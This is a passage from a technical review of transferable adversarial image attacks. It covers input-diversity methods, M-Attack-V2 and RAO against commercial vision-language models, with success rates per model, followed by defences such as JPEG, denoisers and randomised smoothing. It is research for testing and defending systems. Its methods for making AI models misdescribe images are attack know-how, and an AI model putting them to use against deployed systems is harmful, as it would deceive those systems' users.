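Enlarging the image weakened the attack more than shrinking it did, by 14.2 points against 9.1 on the same surrogates and targets. In a separate test with shrinking, replacing bilinear interpolation with bicubic, which blurs less, reduced the drop from 10.4 to 5.1 points. Jiang and Chen take this as evidence that the blur from resizing is what damages a robust surrogate's gradient. They did not test nearest-neighbour resizing, which the 2018 code uses and which does not blend pixels.

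The TI kernel lowered success far more than actual shifts did. On the robust ResNet-50, it lowered success on Swin-B by 18.4 points, from 67.6% to 49.2%, while DI with a probability of 0.5 lowered it by 6.9. (The paper gives the kernel length as 5 for this test but as 15 in its general ImageNet settings.) Actual shifts lowered success by 2.3 points under different conditions, but the gap is still large for a method that is supposed to approximate shifting. TI's shortcut assumes that the gradient stays in place as the image moves, and the gap suggests that it does not.

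Jiang and Chen say that the kernel over-smooths a gradient that is already consistent. But they also found that the gradients of robust networks consist mostly of coarse patterns, which a blur normally changes less than fine ones. To support their explanation, they would therefore need to measure directly what the kernel removes.

### Measuring bias and variance

Jiang and Chen propose a trade-off to explain this. DI moves the gradient away from its original direction, which weakens the attack, but averaging over random copies removes noise, which strengthens it. A robust surrogate has little noise to remove, so the averaging does almost nothing to offset the change in direction.

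To test this, they measured how noisy each surrogate's gradient is. They added random noise of about one brightness level to the image and recorded how much the gradient changed. This splits the gradient into a steady signal, μ, and noise with a variance of σ² at each of the n pixel values. The signal-to-noise ratio is:

ρ = ‖μ‖² / (nσ²)

If ρ is 1, signal and noise are equally strong. They then drew 20 DI copies of each image and computed two further quantities:

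- The bias is the distance between the average DI gradient and the gradient of the unaltered image, divided by the length of the latter.
- The variance ratio is the variance of the 20-copy average divided by the noise in a single gradient of the unaltered image. Below 1, the average is steadier than the single gradient.

The table adds the change in success on Swin-B from the 500-image tests. Apart from the last row, which is a vision transformer, every surrogate is a version of ResNet-50:

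| Surrogate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance ratio | Bias | Change with DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.93 | +13.0 |
| Robust, training limit 2 | 51.6 | 1.79 | 0.96 | −12.5 |
| Robust, training limit 4 | 37.3 | 1.38 | 0.92 | −12.3 |
| Robust, training limit 8 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.95 | −6.6 |
| Robust vision transformer, training limit 8 | 6,502 | 134.5 | 0.59 | −6.1 |

The standard ResNet-50 and the robust one from the main experiment, with a training limit of 4, have almost the same bias (0.93 and 0.92) but very different variance ratios. Averaging leaves 5.7% of the noise on the standard network, but on the robust one the DI average varies more than a single unaltered gradient. The variance ratio was below 1 for all six standard surrogates and above 1 for eight of the nine robust ones.

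The exception is the ResNet-50 with a training limit of 8. Its gradient is as noisy as a standard network's, and its bias and variance ratio match those of a surrogate that DI should help, but with DI it lost 6.6 points on Swin-B and 9.7 on ViT-B. Jiang and Chen acknowledge that something other than these two quantities must determine the outcome in this case. The size of the loss does not follow the variance ratio either. The robust vision transformer has a ratio almost a hundred times that of the robust ResNet-50 with a training limit of 4, but the transformer loses only half as much.

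The comparison also favours DI because it sets an average of 20 DI gradients against a single unaltered one, whereas the attack uses one DI copy per step. Without the averaging, the ratios would be 20 times as large, or about 1.1 for the standard ResNet-50 and 28 for the robust one. A single DI gradient is therefore slightly noisier than an unaltered gradient even on the standard network. The ratio is still much higher for the robust network, but any reduction in noise during a real attack has to come from momentum.

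Averaging over more random draws does not seem to fix the problem for the robust surrogate. In a separate test that averaged 20 draws at each step, adding DI to SSA still lowered the robust surrogate's success on Swin-B by 6.6 points but raised the standard surrogate's by 7.8. Averaging that many draws removes most of the random scatter, so the displacement probably causes much of the harm.

The bias measure mixes changes of direction with changes of length, but only direction matters much to MI-FGSM. Based on the constants Jiang and Chen report, DI turned the standard network's gradient by about 67 degrees and the robust network's by about 59, yet it still improved transfer from the standard network. A large turn may do little harm if the original gradient was mostly noise.

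Transfer depends on whether DI brings the surrogate's gradient closer to the target's. Jiang and Chen measured this as the change in the cosine between the signs of the two gradients. For the standard ResNet-50, the cosine rose by 0.005 on average, and the change was distinguishable from zero on all three targets. For the robust surrogates, it fell by 0.0004, and the change was distinguishable from zero on only two of nine surrogate-target pairs. This shift, measured at the original image, is too small to account for a ten-point drop in success.

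Measurements along the whole attack were more informative. On all eight pairs tested, average agreement with the target's gradient and attack success rose or fell together when DI was added. This gives some support to the idea of misleading gradients, since on robust surrogates DI tends to turn the attack away from the target's gradient. But this is an average tendency, and it can seldom be used to tell which images will fail. For individual images, the best of these statistics explained about 12% of the variation in whether DI changed the outcome.

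### A crossover between help and harm

Jiang and Chen also built a simple mathematical model of the trade-off. It assumes that the signal μ is the direction that works on the target and that resizing acts on every gradient in the same fixed way. Three constants describe the effect of DI:

- c is the cosine of the angle between the signal before and after resizing.
- g is the squared length of the resized signal divided by that of the original.
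- κ (kappa) is the share of the noise that remains after resizing and averaging.

The model rates an attack direction by how much of its length, on average, lies along μ. The squares of these ratings are:

- without DI: ρ / (1 + ρ)
- with DI: c²ρ / (ρ + κ/g)

Setting the two equal gives c²(1 + ρ) = ρ + κ/g, and solving for ρ gives the crossover:

ρ* = (c² − κ/g) / (1 − c²)

DI helps if the surrogate's signal-to-noise ratio is below ρ* and hurts if the ratio is above it. This result requires c > 0 and κ/g < c² < 1.

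With the illustrative values c = 0.95, g = 0.9 and κ = 0.02, c² is 0.9025 and κ/g is about 0.022, so the crossover is 0.880 / 0.0975, or about 9. DI raises the squared rating from 0.50 to 0.88 for a noisy surrogate with ρ = 1, but lowers it from 0.97 to 0.90 for a steady one with ρ = 37. As ρ grows without limit, the squared rating approaches 1 without DI and c² with it, so DI must eventually lower it. Jiang and Chen concede that this is close to true by definition, because changing a direction that is already perfect can only make it worse.

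The model shows that a crossover is possible, but its assumptions do not fit real networks well. When Jiang and Chen tried to describe the measured DI gradients as a fixed operation on the original ones, the error vector was longer than the original gradient. The real values of c are also much smaller than in the example, about 0.39 for the standard ResNet-50.

To test the theory, they estimated the constants for each surrogate, using a version of the formula that allows for random transformations, and fixed the predictions before running the attacks. The formula predicted that DI would hurt all seven new surrogates. It was right for two, but DI helped the five standard ones by 10 to 23 points. With the same constants, the formula predicts that DI hurts the standard ResNet-50 above a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.03. The model's actual ratio is 1.0, yet DI raised its average success by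 almost 15 points.

The predictor fails partly because it assumed 20 copies per step, while the attack uses one. It still fails when this is corrected, because six of the seven surrogates then have no crossover.

### Deciding when to switch DI off

The correction that Jiang and Chen propose is simpler than the theory and works better. It uses a measure called local gradient consistency:

LGC = (1/K) · Σₖ cos(∇J(x, y), ∇J(x + ξₖ, y))

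The measure is the average cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradients at K = 5 noisy copies, where the random noise ξₖ changes each pixel value by at most one brightness level. For a two-pixel image with gradient (3, 1), a noisy copy with gradient (3, 1.2) gives a cosine of 0.998, while one with gradient (1, 3) gives 0.6. The standard ResNet-50 scored about 0.65, and the robust one in the main experiment scored 0.98.

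The attacker averages the measure over a small batch of images; 50 are enough. If the average is above 0.92, the attacker turns DI off, and otherwise applies it with a probability of 0.8. Measuring 50 images adds about 5% to the time needed to attack 1,000 images.

Jiang and Chen fixed the threshold and their predictions before testing seven ImageNet surrogates they had not attacked before. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect for all seven. DI raised attack success by 9.8 to 23.3 points with the five standard networks, which had scores between 0.39 and 0.90. It lowered success by 2.2 and 0.8 points with the two robust networks, which had scores of almost exactly 1, though the smaller loss was not distinguishable from zero.

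The score separates two groups but does not measure how much DI will help. ViT-B/16 scored 0.90, just below the threshold, and still gained 13 points. Applying the rule to each image separately worked badly for the same reason. On ViT-B/16, it switched DI off for 62% of the images and lost 7.4 points compared with leaving DI on.

The rule worked less well on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, two of the four standard networks scored above 0.92, so the rule was to switch DI off for both. This was right for one, which DI harmed, but wrong for the other, which DI helped by about three points against a standard target. On CIFAR-100, the rule was right for three of seven surrogates. There was little to predict, since DI changed success by only −0.1 to +1.5 points, and for three surrogates the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

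The rule also fails on the robust ResNet-50 with a training limit of 8, which contradicts the bias and variance account. That network scores 0.80, so the rule leaves DI on, which weakens the attack. Jiang and Chen suspect that ResNet-50 is too small for such strong adversarial training, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to 54.5%. A larger network with the same training limit scored 1.00, but it also differed in architecture and training method.

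An attacker usually knows how their surrogate was trained, so they could switch DI off for robust surrogates. Jiang and Chen compared this approach with their rule on 27 combinations of model and dataset, and each was right on 21. Their measurement could still be useful for a downloaded or modified network whose training history is unknown, but they have not tested it on one.

### How DI can overstate a defence

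Researchers also use transfer attacks to estimate how well a model resists attackers, and a weaker attack makes the model look safer. In the main experiment, the four targets resisted 34.3% of the images computed on the robust surrogate with DI and 24.0% of those computed on it without DI. An evaluator who left DI on by default would therefore overestimate the targets' robustness by about ten percentage points.

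Those four targets had no defences, and the evidence for defended ones is weaker. On CIFAR-10, DI lowered the success rate of attacks made with one robust surrogate by 6.8 points against a standard VGG-16 but raised it by 0.1 against an adversarially trained target. All the CIFAR-100 targets were robust too, which may be one reason the effect almost disappeared there. Jiang and Chen's warning is best supported for undefended networks, but evaluators usually most want to measure the robustness of defended ones.

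The warning also may not apply to groups of surrogates. When Xie and colleagues attacked six networks at once, two of them adversarially trained, adding DI more than doubled the success rate of MI-FGSM on the hardest target. Jiang and Chen did not test such combinations.

Some published results may nevertheless understate what robust surrogates can do. Springer and colleagues used DI, TI and momentum in all their attacks, so the decline they found at higher robustness may partly reflect transformations that weaken the attack more as robustness increases. In a small targeted test by Jiang and Chen, DI lowered the robust surrogate's success from 5.2% to 3.6% on Inception-v3 and from 2.7% to 1.8% on Swin-B. The sweep over training limits suggests that DI is only part of the reason, because transfer to Swin-B also declined without it. Repeating the targeted experiments without the transformations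 would show how much they contribute to the decline.

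## Random crops and unstable gradients in vision-language models

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker can raise the loss on the correct one. A vision-language model reads an image together with text and answers in words, so it has no such label. Transfer attacks on these models usually act on an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content have similar embeddings. The attacker changes one image until its embedding resembles that of a second, unrelated image, and the attack succeeds if the target model then describes the second image.

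### Matching crops instead of whole images

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, which compares random crops of the two images. At each step it changes the pixels to increase

cos( f(T(x′)), f(T′(z)) )

x′ is the image under attack, z is the reference image, and f is the surrogate's encoder. T and T′ take random crops and enlarge them to the encoder's input size. M-Attack averages this cosine similarity over several openly available encoders, mostly versions of CLIP, which is trained to give photographs and their captions similar embeddings.

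The crops replace DI's resizing and padding but change the image much more. The 2018 version of DI enlarges an image by at most 10%. A crop that covers half of the image's area and keeps its aspect ratio has to grow by 41% in height and width to return to the original size.

Li and colleagues began using random crops after studying failed attacks. When earlier attacks failed, GPT-4o described between 6% and 21% of the images in vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract", and Gemini 2.0 did so for 45% to 76%. Li and colleagues concluded that the perturbations lacked the detail needed to suggest a definite object. Random crops require many different parts of the image to resemble the reference, which should force more detail into the perturbation.

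Their comparison of whole images with crops showed the same overfitting pattern seen in classifiers. Matching whole images brought the embeddings closest together on the surrogates but transferred worst. Cropping the image under attack produced most of the improvement in transfer, and cropping the reference as well had little effect. Rotating or shifting the image, which also pushes parts of it out of the frame, worked reasonably well, but changing its colours did not.

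### Gradients that hardly agree

Zhao and colleagues, from the same research group, then measured how closely the gradients from different crops agree. (Their model of a shared direction and a residual was described earlier, with Gradient Refining.) They kept the reference fixed, drew two random crops of the image under attack and computed the cosine between their gradients. They measured overlap as the area shared by both crops divided by the total area they cover together. When this overlap was below 0.8, the cosine was below 0.1.

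An overlap of 0.8 is a close match. Two crops of equal size overlap this much when one is shifted sideways by a ninth of its width. Most pairs in M-Attack overlap less. Each crop covers between half of the image and all of it. If every area in that range is equally likely, the difference in size alone puts 45% of pairs below 0.8, even before counting differences in position.

In the attack itself, the reference crop also changes at every step. Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine between successive gradients was then close to zero, averaged over 200 runs. The gradients were almost at right angles, so the attacker could infer very little about the next gradient from the current one.

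Gradients can be useful even when the cosine between them is low. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero, or somewhat more if a few pixels dominate. A cosine of 0.05 would therefore indicate a common component, even though it would look like noise on a graph. Presumably, M-Attack succeeds as often as it does because such a component adds up over hundreds of steps while the rest of the gradients partly cancels.

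An attacker could make successive gradients agree almost perfectly by using the whole image at every step, but Li and colleagues found that this version transferred worst. Agreement is therefore not a goal in itself. The difficulty is to keep the crops varied without letting each step depend too heavily on the peculiarities of a single crop.

### Why the patch grid matters

Zhao and colleagues trace the disagreement between crops of the attacked image to how vision transformers process an image. These models first cut the input along a fixed grid into square patches, often 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. They then turn each patch into one vector, called a token, by taking weighted sums of its pixels, with separate weights for each position in the patch.

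Suppose the patches are 16 pixels wide and the image moves 8 pixels to the right. A pixel that was third from the left edge of its patch is now eleventh, so its gradient comes back through different weights. Half the pixels that shared its patch are now in another one, which changes the token too. Self-attention, in which every token draws on all the others, then spreads these changes across the whole image.

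The gradients are also uneven, with large values at a few pixels and small ones elsewhere, so a slight misalignment can greatly reduce the cosine similarity between two crops' gradients. If a row of gradient entries is 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 for one crop and 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 for the other, the cosine is zero. The smoother rows 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 are also one pixel apart, but their cosine is 0.8.

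ResNet-50 slides the same small filters over the image in overlapping positions instead of dividing it into a grid of separate patches. Nearly the same weights therefore process an object when it moves, and its gradient moves with it. (TI instead assumes that the gradient stays in place while the image moves.) In Zhao and colleagues' examples, ResNet-50's gradient pattern stayed consistent between crops with a large overlap, while that of the vision transformers changed drastically.

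This explanation is plausible but only partly tested. The contrast with ResNet-50 is based on example gradient maps. The crops also enlarge the image by different amounts, so the measured similarities combine the effects of shifting and rescaling. Jiang and Chen found that these effects differ considerably on classifiers. A cleaner test would shift the whole image one pixel at a time without rescaling it. If the grid is responsible, the similarity should partly recover at a shift of one full patch, when most patches again contain the same pixels.

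Tests with different surrogates provide some indirect support. Zhao and colleagues found that transfer was hardest between encoders with different patch sizes. Against Claude 3.7, attacks using a pair of surrogates with 32-pixel patches succeeded on 70% of images, while attacks using three pairs with smaller patches succeeded on 5% to 16%. Against GPT-4o, the pairs with smaller patches did better, at 91% to 96% compared with 79% for the 32-pixel pair. However, the encoders also differed in their training, and the companies have not published the design of the targets' vision components.

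### Averaging the crops and steadying the reference

The corrected attack, M-Attack-V2, makes three main changes. The first is to average gradients, as Gradient Refining does, here over ten crops of the current image per step. Zhao and colleagues justify the averaging with the variance bound discussed earlier.

Cropping the attacked image changes which part of the perturbation the encoder processes, but cropping the reference image changes the target embedding. If the reference shows a dog on a beach, one crop may contain mostly dog and the next mostly sand. The second change in M-Attack-V2 is therefore to alter the reference only slightly and add a few auxiliary images with similar embeddings, such as other photographs of dogs on beaches. The target embeddings still vary, but they should all belong to the intended subject.

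Zhao and colleagues support this with two upper bounds on the distance from the original reference embedding. For a heavily cropped reference, the distance is at most Lα, where α is the average change to the pixels and L limits how quickly the embedding changes with them. For an auxiliary image, the distance is at most Lα̃ + δ, where α̃ is the smaller change made to that image and δ bounds its average distance from the reference before any change. The second bound is smaller only if δ is less than L(α − α̃), and even then the distance itself may not be shorter. The argument therefore makes using auxiliary images reasonable but does not prove that it helps transfer.

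The third change is momentum, a running average of gradients in which older ones gradually fade. The attack also divides each pixel's averaged gradient by the typical size of that pixel's recent gradients, so that a few very large entries do not dominate. This update replaces the sign function. On Claude 3.7, the attack succeeded on 67% of images with this update, 57% with MI-FGSM's update and 46% with plain sign steps. The choice made less difference on GPT-4o, where all three succeeded on at least 96%.

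With these corrections, the cosine between successive steps rose from near zero to about 0.2. Averaging alone could produce an increase of that size. If the gradients from two single crops have an average cosine of c, and apart from their common component they are unrelated, then the cosine between two averages of K crops is about

K·c / (1 + (K − 1)·c)

With ten crops, a cosine of 0.2 requires a c of only 0.024, which could reasonably be described as "near zero". The same formula predicts a cosine of about 0.7 for a hundred crops. Zhao and colleagues found that a hundred crops improved the optimisation somewhat more than ten did, so measuring the cosine with a hundred crops would be a simple way to check whether the crops' errors are unrelated.

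### How much the averaging contributes

To separate the parts, Zhao and colleagues removed them from the complete attack and tested the results on two of OpenAI's current models. All four versions use the same surrogates:

| Version of the attack | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 58% | 68% |
| Without averaging over crops | 44% | 57% |
| Without averaging or auxiliary images | 32% | 49% |
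| Without momentum | 46% | 70% |

Without averaging over crops, the attack scores 14 points lower on GPT-6 Luna and 11 points lower on GPT-6 Astra. Removing the auxiliary images as well lowers the scores by another 12 and 8 points, so the steadier reference they provide contributes nearly as much. Momentum helps on one model and makes no clear difference on the other, perhaps because averaging has already removed much of the noise that momentum would otherwise remove.

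These differences are not much larger than the variation between experiments. In the main comparison, the complete attack succeeded on 76% of images for GPT-6 Luna and 60% for GPT-6 Astra, which is 18 points higher and 8 points lower than in the table. Each test used 100 pairs of images, so a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about five points. The ablation is convincing evidence for the direction of averaging's effect, because it is the same for both models, but not for its exact size.

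On the harder targets, success continued to rise with more crops. Increasing the number of crops per step from five to forty raised the success rate from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol. On GPT-6 Luna, the success rate varied between 58% and 80% over the tested settings, with no consistent trend.

The corrected attack also computes many more gradients than the original, so the ablation has the same weakness as the tests of Gradient Refining. A smaller version, with two crops and two auxiliary images per step, allows a fairer comparison. It took 24 seconds per image, against 22 for M-Attack, because the hardware processed the crops together. Success still rose by 13 points on Claude 3.7 and 6 points on GPT-4o. This suggests that the gain does not depend on much extra computing time, though it does not separate the effect of averaging from that of the other changes.

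### Success on current commercial models

Zhao and colleagues attacked six commercial models with a perturbation limit of 16. They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs for every model except Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| Target | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
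| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The corrected attack has lower success rates on all five models in the larger test than in the smaller one, but it still beats M-Attack by 10 to 29 points. The 52-point gain on GPT-6 Luna in the smaller test was largely due to chance in the sample or the run.

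Which models are hardest to fool has changed since Li and colleagues published the original M-Attack. In early 2025, it succeeded on 95% of images for GPT-4o and 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the 2026 models, the GPT family is harder to fool and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is among the easier targets. GPT models became harder to fool only recently, since M-Attack still reached 98% on GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. Success fell only to 93% at the highest setting, so more reasoning gave GPT-5 little protection.

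The choice of surrogates matters as much here as it does for classifiers. Adding two surrogate encoders trained by other methods raised the corrected attack's success from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The attack method also matters. With the same five surrogates, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 74% of images for GPT-6 Astra, while MPCAttack, a competing 2026 method, succeeded on 48%.

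The attack is much weaker at smaller perturbation limits. It succeeded on 44% to 51% of images for the three GPT-6 models at a limit of 8, and on no more than 20% at a limit of 4.

### What counts as a success

The target model writes captions instead of predicting a label, so these percentages depend on a judgement about text. The model captions both the altered image and the reference image, and a language model scores the similarity of the two captions. A score above 0.3 counts as a success. In the 2026 tests, GPT-6.1 Sol did the scoring, even though it was also one of the targets.

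A second measure is how often a caption matches at least a quarter, at least half, or all of the keywords that people assigned to the reference image, such as "kid, eating, cake". M-Attack-V2 scored 69%, 50% and 20% on GPT-6 Astra, and 99%, 88% and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

An attack can score well above zero by chance on the loosest keyword measure, which requires a caption to match a quarter of the keywords. AttackVLM, an early method, succeeded on only 0% to 3% of images by caption similarity on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the captions matched a quarter of the keywords in 13% to 17% of cases, presumably because unrelated images share some common keywords. Running the same test on unaltered images would measure the chance level directly.

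Both measures test for the reference image's content but do not require the original content to disappear. A caption could therefore count as a success even if it mentions both scenes or describes the image as distorted. GPT-o3, for example, sometimes identified suspicious patterns and zoomed in on them, but its final answer still matched the reference image. The attack on GPT-o3 succeeded on 98% of images by caption similarity.

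The tests also cover only image description, so they do not show how often an altered image would change the answer to a specific question or affect a task in which the model has other information. An altered image that fails to produce the reference's caption may still have caused some other error.

People noticed many of the changes when they were looking for them. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, participants identified 42% of the altered images at a limit of 16 and 27% at a limit of 8. They correctly recognised 98% of the unaltered images in the first test and 93% in the second.

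### Recombining past gradients

Momentum and averaging over crops are both ways to find one steady direction. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (November 2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues instead use past gradients to try several directions. They argue that following the current gradient can trap an attack on a path that suits only the surrogate.

At each step, the image attack in a method called RAO forms ten random combinations of the current gradient and all earlier ones. The weights in each combination add up to one. Half of the combinations use only positive weights, so their values always lie between the smallest and largest of these gradients. For example, if a pixel's gradients at three steps were +4, −2 and +1, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would give +0.7. The other half allow negative weights, so their values can fall outside that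 range. With the same gradients, weights of 1.5, −0.6 and 0.1 would give +7.3.

The attack moves a short distance in each of the ten directions and keeps the points that pass a test on the surrogate. It then computes a gradient at each of these points and at the current image, takes the signs, and adds up the steps. In effect, the attack uses past gradients to choose where to sample new ones, much like the gradient-guided sampling of Niu and colleagues.

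The test is lenient because a point only has to do better on the surrogate than the unaltered image, not better than the current adversarial image. After a few successful steps, almost any nearby point should pass, so the selection probably removes few directions later in the attack.

Shen and colleagues tested RAO on four families of open models: CLIP, ALBEF, TCL and BLIP. In their main task, a model matches photographs with captions, and the attack succeeds if the correct match no longer comes first. RAO's average success rate on the other models was 47% to 71%, depending on the surrogate, and was 5 to 8 percentage points above that of the best competing method. These figures are for attacks that change both the text and the image.

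The ablation gives the past gradients a much smaller role. With CLIP as the surrogate and TCL as the target, these were the success rates:

| Version | Finding the caption for an image | Finding the image for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text attack | 33.8% | 53.0% |
| Text attack only | 20.1% | 40.4% |
| Image attack only | 13.9% | 18.7% |
| Image attack without recombined gradients | 11.6% | 16.6% |
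| Image attack without recombined gradients or random transformations | 5.3% | 9.1% |

Recombining gradients adds about two points to the image attack, while the random transformations, which include crops, shifts and resizing with padding, add six to seven. Recombining also requires up to eleven gradients per step instead of one. A fair control would use those extra gradients for more transformed copies, as M-Attack-V2 does.

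The success rates of the two methods are not comparable, because RAO is designed to break the match between an image and its caption with a perturbation limit of only 2, while M-Attack-V2 is designed to produce a particular description with a limit of 16. Shen and colleagues also did not test commercial models. In their experiments, the transformations improved transfer more than the recombined gradients did.

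The paper also offers a proof that its perturbations depend less on interactions between pixels, a property that earlier work had linked to better transfer. The proof concerns a simplified attack that computes a single gradient at the plain average of all past perturbations. It leaves out the random weights, the selection and the summing of several steps, which distinguish the method from momentum.

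## Defences against transferred examples

Some defences process an image before classifying it, to try to destroy the perturbation. Others train the classifier to give the right answer despite the perturbation. Both can cause mistakes on unaltered images. Most studies count every image that a defended model gets wrong as a success for the attack, although only the errors beyond the model's clean error (the share of unaltered images it misclassifies) are due to the attack.

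### Random resizing and padding

The defence that inspired DI puts two random layers in front of an existing classifier, which needs no retraining. In 2017, Xie and colleagues tested it against three attackers who differed in how much they knew. The least informed ignored the random layers. A better informed attacker computed the perturbation for a single arrangement, with the image at its original size in the centre of the frame. The strongest computed it for 21 arrangements at once, combining five sizes with up to five positions.

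The table shows how many attacked images the defended networks classified correctly. DeepFool, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image. The last column is based on 500 images and the others on 5,000.

| Defended network | Attack | Layers ignored | One arrangement | 21 arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | FGSM, limit 10 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
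| Inception-v3 | DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Inception-v3 | Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | FGSM, limit 10 | 94.3% | 95.2% | 87.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | DeepFool | 99.1% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | Carlini–Wagner | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

The defence also cost little accuracy, between 0.7 and 2.7 percentage points on images that the bare networks all classified correctly.

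The defence looked strong partly because two of these attacks change the image as little as possible. Such small changes often failed even when the image could be placed in only a few positions. Xie and colleagues placed a 330-pixel image in a 331-pixel frame, which allows four positions, and computed Carlini–Wagner adversarial images for three of them. At the fourth position, Inception-v3 still classified 70.2% of the images correctly. The adversarially trained network also resisted FGSM, which makes larger changes, but it already classified 90.2% of those images correctly without the defence's layers.

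An attacker does not need to use all 12,528 arrangements, because Expectation over Transformation needs only a random sample at each step. Xie and colleagues considered an attack on all of them the strongest possible but thought it computationally impossible, and a later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), repeats their argument. An attack on a fixed set of 21 arrangements can overfit to that set. Inception-v3 classified Carlini–Wagner images correctly only 0.6% of the time in the arrangements the attacker had used, but 62.9% of the time in random ones.

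The random layers do little against perturbations that come from a different network. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation*, attacked the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 and the resizing defence, which normally uses that network as its classifier. Across 24 combinations of surrogate and transformation, success against the defence was between 5.9 points lower and 2.2 points higher than against the bare network. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, for example, DI succeeded on 20.9% of images without the random layers and 22.4% with them. This is probably because a small change of size or position seldom destroys a perturbation that has survived a change of network. The layers did halve the success of MI-FGSM in the test against the 2017 competition defences, but the surrogates in that test included the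 defence's own classifier.

### JPEG compression and total variance minimisation

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, using larger steps for fine waves than for broad ones. For example, if the step is 20 for a fine wave and 12 for a broad one, and a perturbation adds 7 units of the fine wave and 35 of the broad one to a block that contained neither, the fine wave is rounded to 0 and removed, while the broad one is rounded to 36 and remains.

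Total variance minimisation discards a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The reconstruction must closely match the remaining pixels while keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels small, so it also removes fine patterns more thoroughly than coarse ones.

Smooth perturbations should therefore get through both defences, and in the 2019 tests the combination of DI, TI and momentum fooled each of them on about 80% of images. JPEG's rounding step also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a white-box attack that differentiates through it gets no usable direction. A transfer attack doesn't need that gradient, so JPEG can look more effective against a careless white-box attack than against a transferred one.

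Guo and colleagues' attack also favours coarse patterns. At each step, it averages the gradient at the current image with gradients from six copies, blurred and then shrunk by dropping every other row, every other column or both. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it succeeded on an average of 32.8% of images across seven defences, compared with 13.0% for DI and 17.0% for TI. Part of the gain may come from averaging, since it computes seven gradients per step and DI and TI compute one.

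### Denoisers and purifiers

The high-level guided denoiser, which won the 2017 defence competition, is a network that estimates the perturbation so that the defence can subtract it. Its developers trained it to minimise

‖f(x′ − d(x′)) − f(x)‖₁

Here x is the original image, x′ the adversarial one, d the denoiser's estimate of the perturbation, and f the response of one of the classifier's last layers. Small errors left in the pixels can grow as they pass through the classifier, so the training compares these late responses instead of the pixels. The denoiser is trained on examples of particular attacks. The classifier is usually an ordinary one, with no protection against perturbations the denoiser fails to remove.

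The neural representation purifier (NRP) is a network trained to remove perturbations from images. DiffPure instead uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure adds enough Gaussian noise to an image to mask a faint perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.

The purifiers NRP and DiffPure have nearly opposite weaknesses. In their 2023 comparison, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested CDA, an attack that uses a trained generator network to produce coarse, texture-like perturbations. It succeeded on 3.9% of images against NRP and 62.0% against DiffPure. A variant of MI-FGSM with finer patterns succeeded on 93.3% against NRP and 20.4% against DiffPure. They attribute this to the fact that NRP was trained on coarse perturbations, while DiffPure is designed to remove fine-grained noise.

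NRP's lowest figure, 2.0% against another generator network, is well below its 9.8% error on clean images. The purifier apparently damages some clean images that would have stayed recognisable if they had carried the kind of perturbation it is designed to remove.

### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

Ensemble adversarial training trains a network on perturbed images computed on other, fixed networks as well as on the network itself. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the network's own perturbations and recomputes them as it learns, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reduced this to a single FGSM step per image and trained an ImageNet classifier in 12 hours. It trained its classifiers for perturbation limits of 2 or 4, while transfer attacks usually have a limit of 16.

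Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image with Gaussian noise added and returns the most common label. It comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the classifier gives the top label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. But a perturbation that changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 16 levels out of 255 has a length of about 24.3. The guarantee therefore does not cover the usual transfer attacks, and only experiments can show how well smoothing resists them.

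### Separating the attack from the clean error

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report the error on unaltered images alongside the results of their attacks, so readers can see how much error the attack adds. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with the same images and the same five copies per step for DI and TI as in their comparison of DI with its successors. The table gives the share of images that each defended model misclassified. PubDef is a defence aimed specifically at transfer attacks.

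| Defence | Unaltered images | Plain iterative attack | DI | TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
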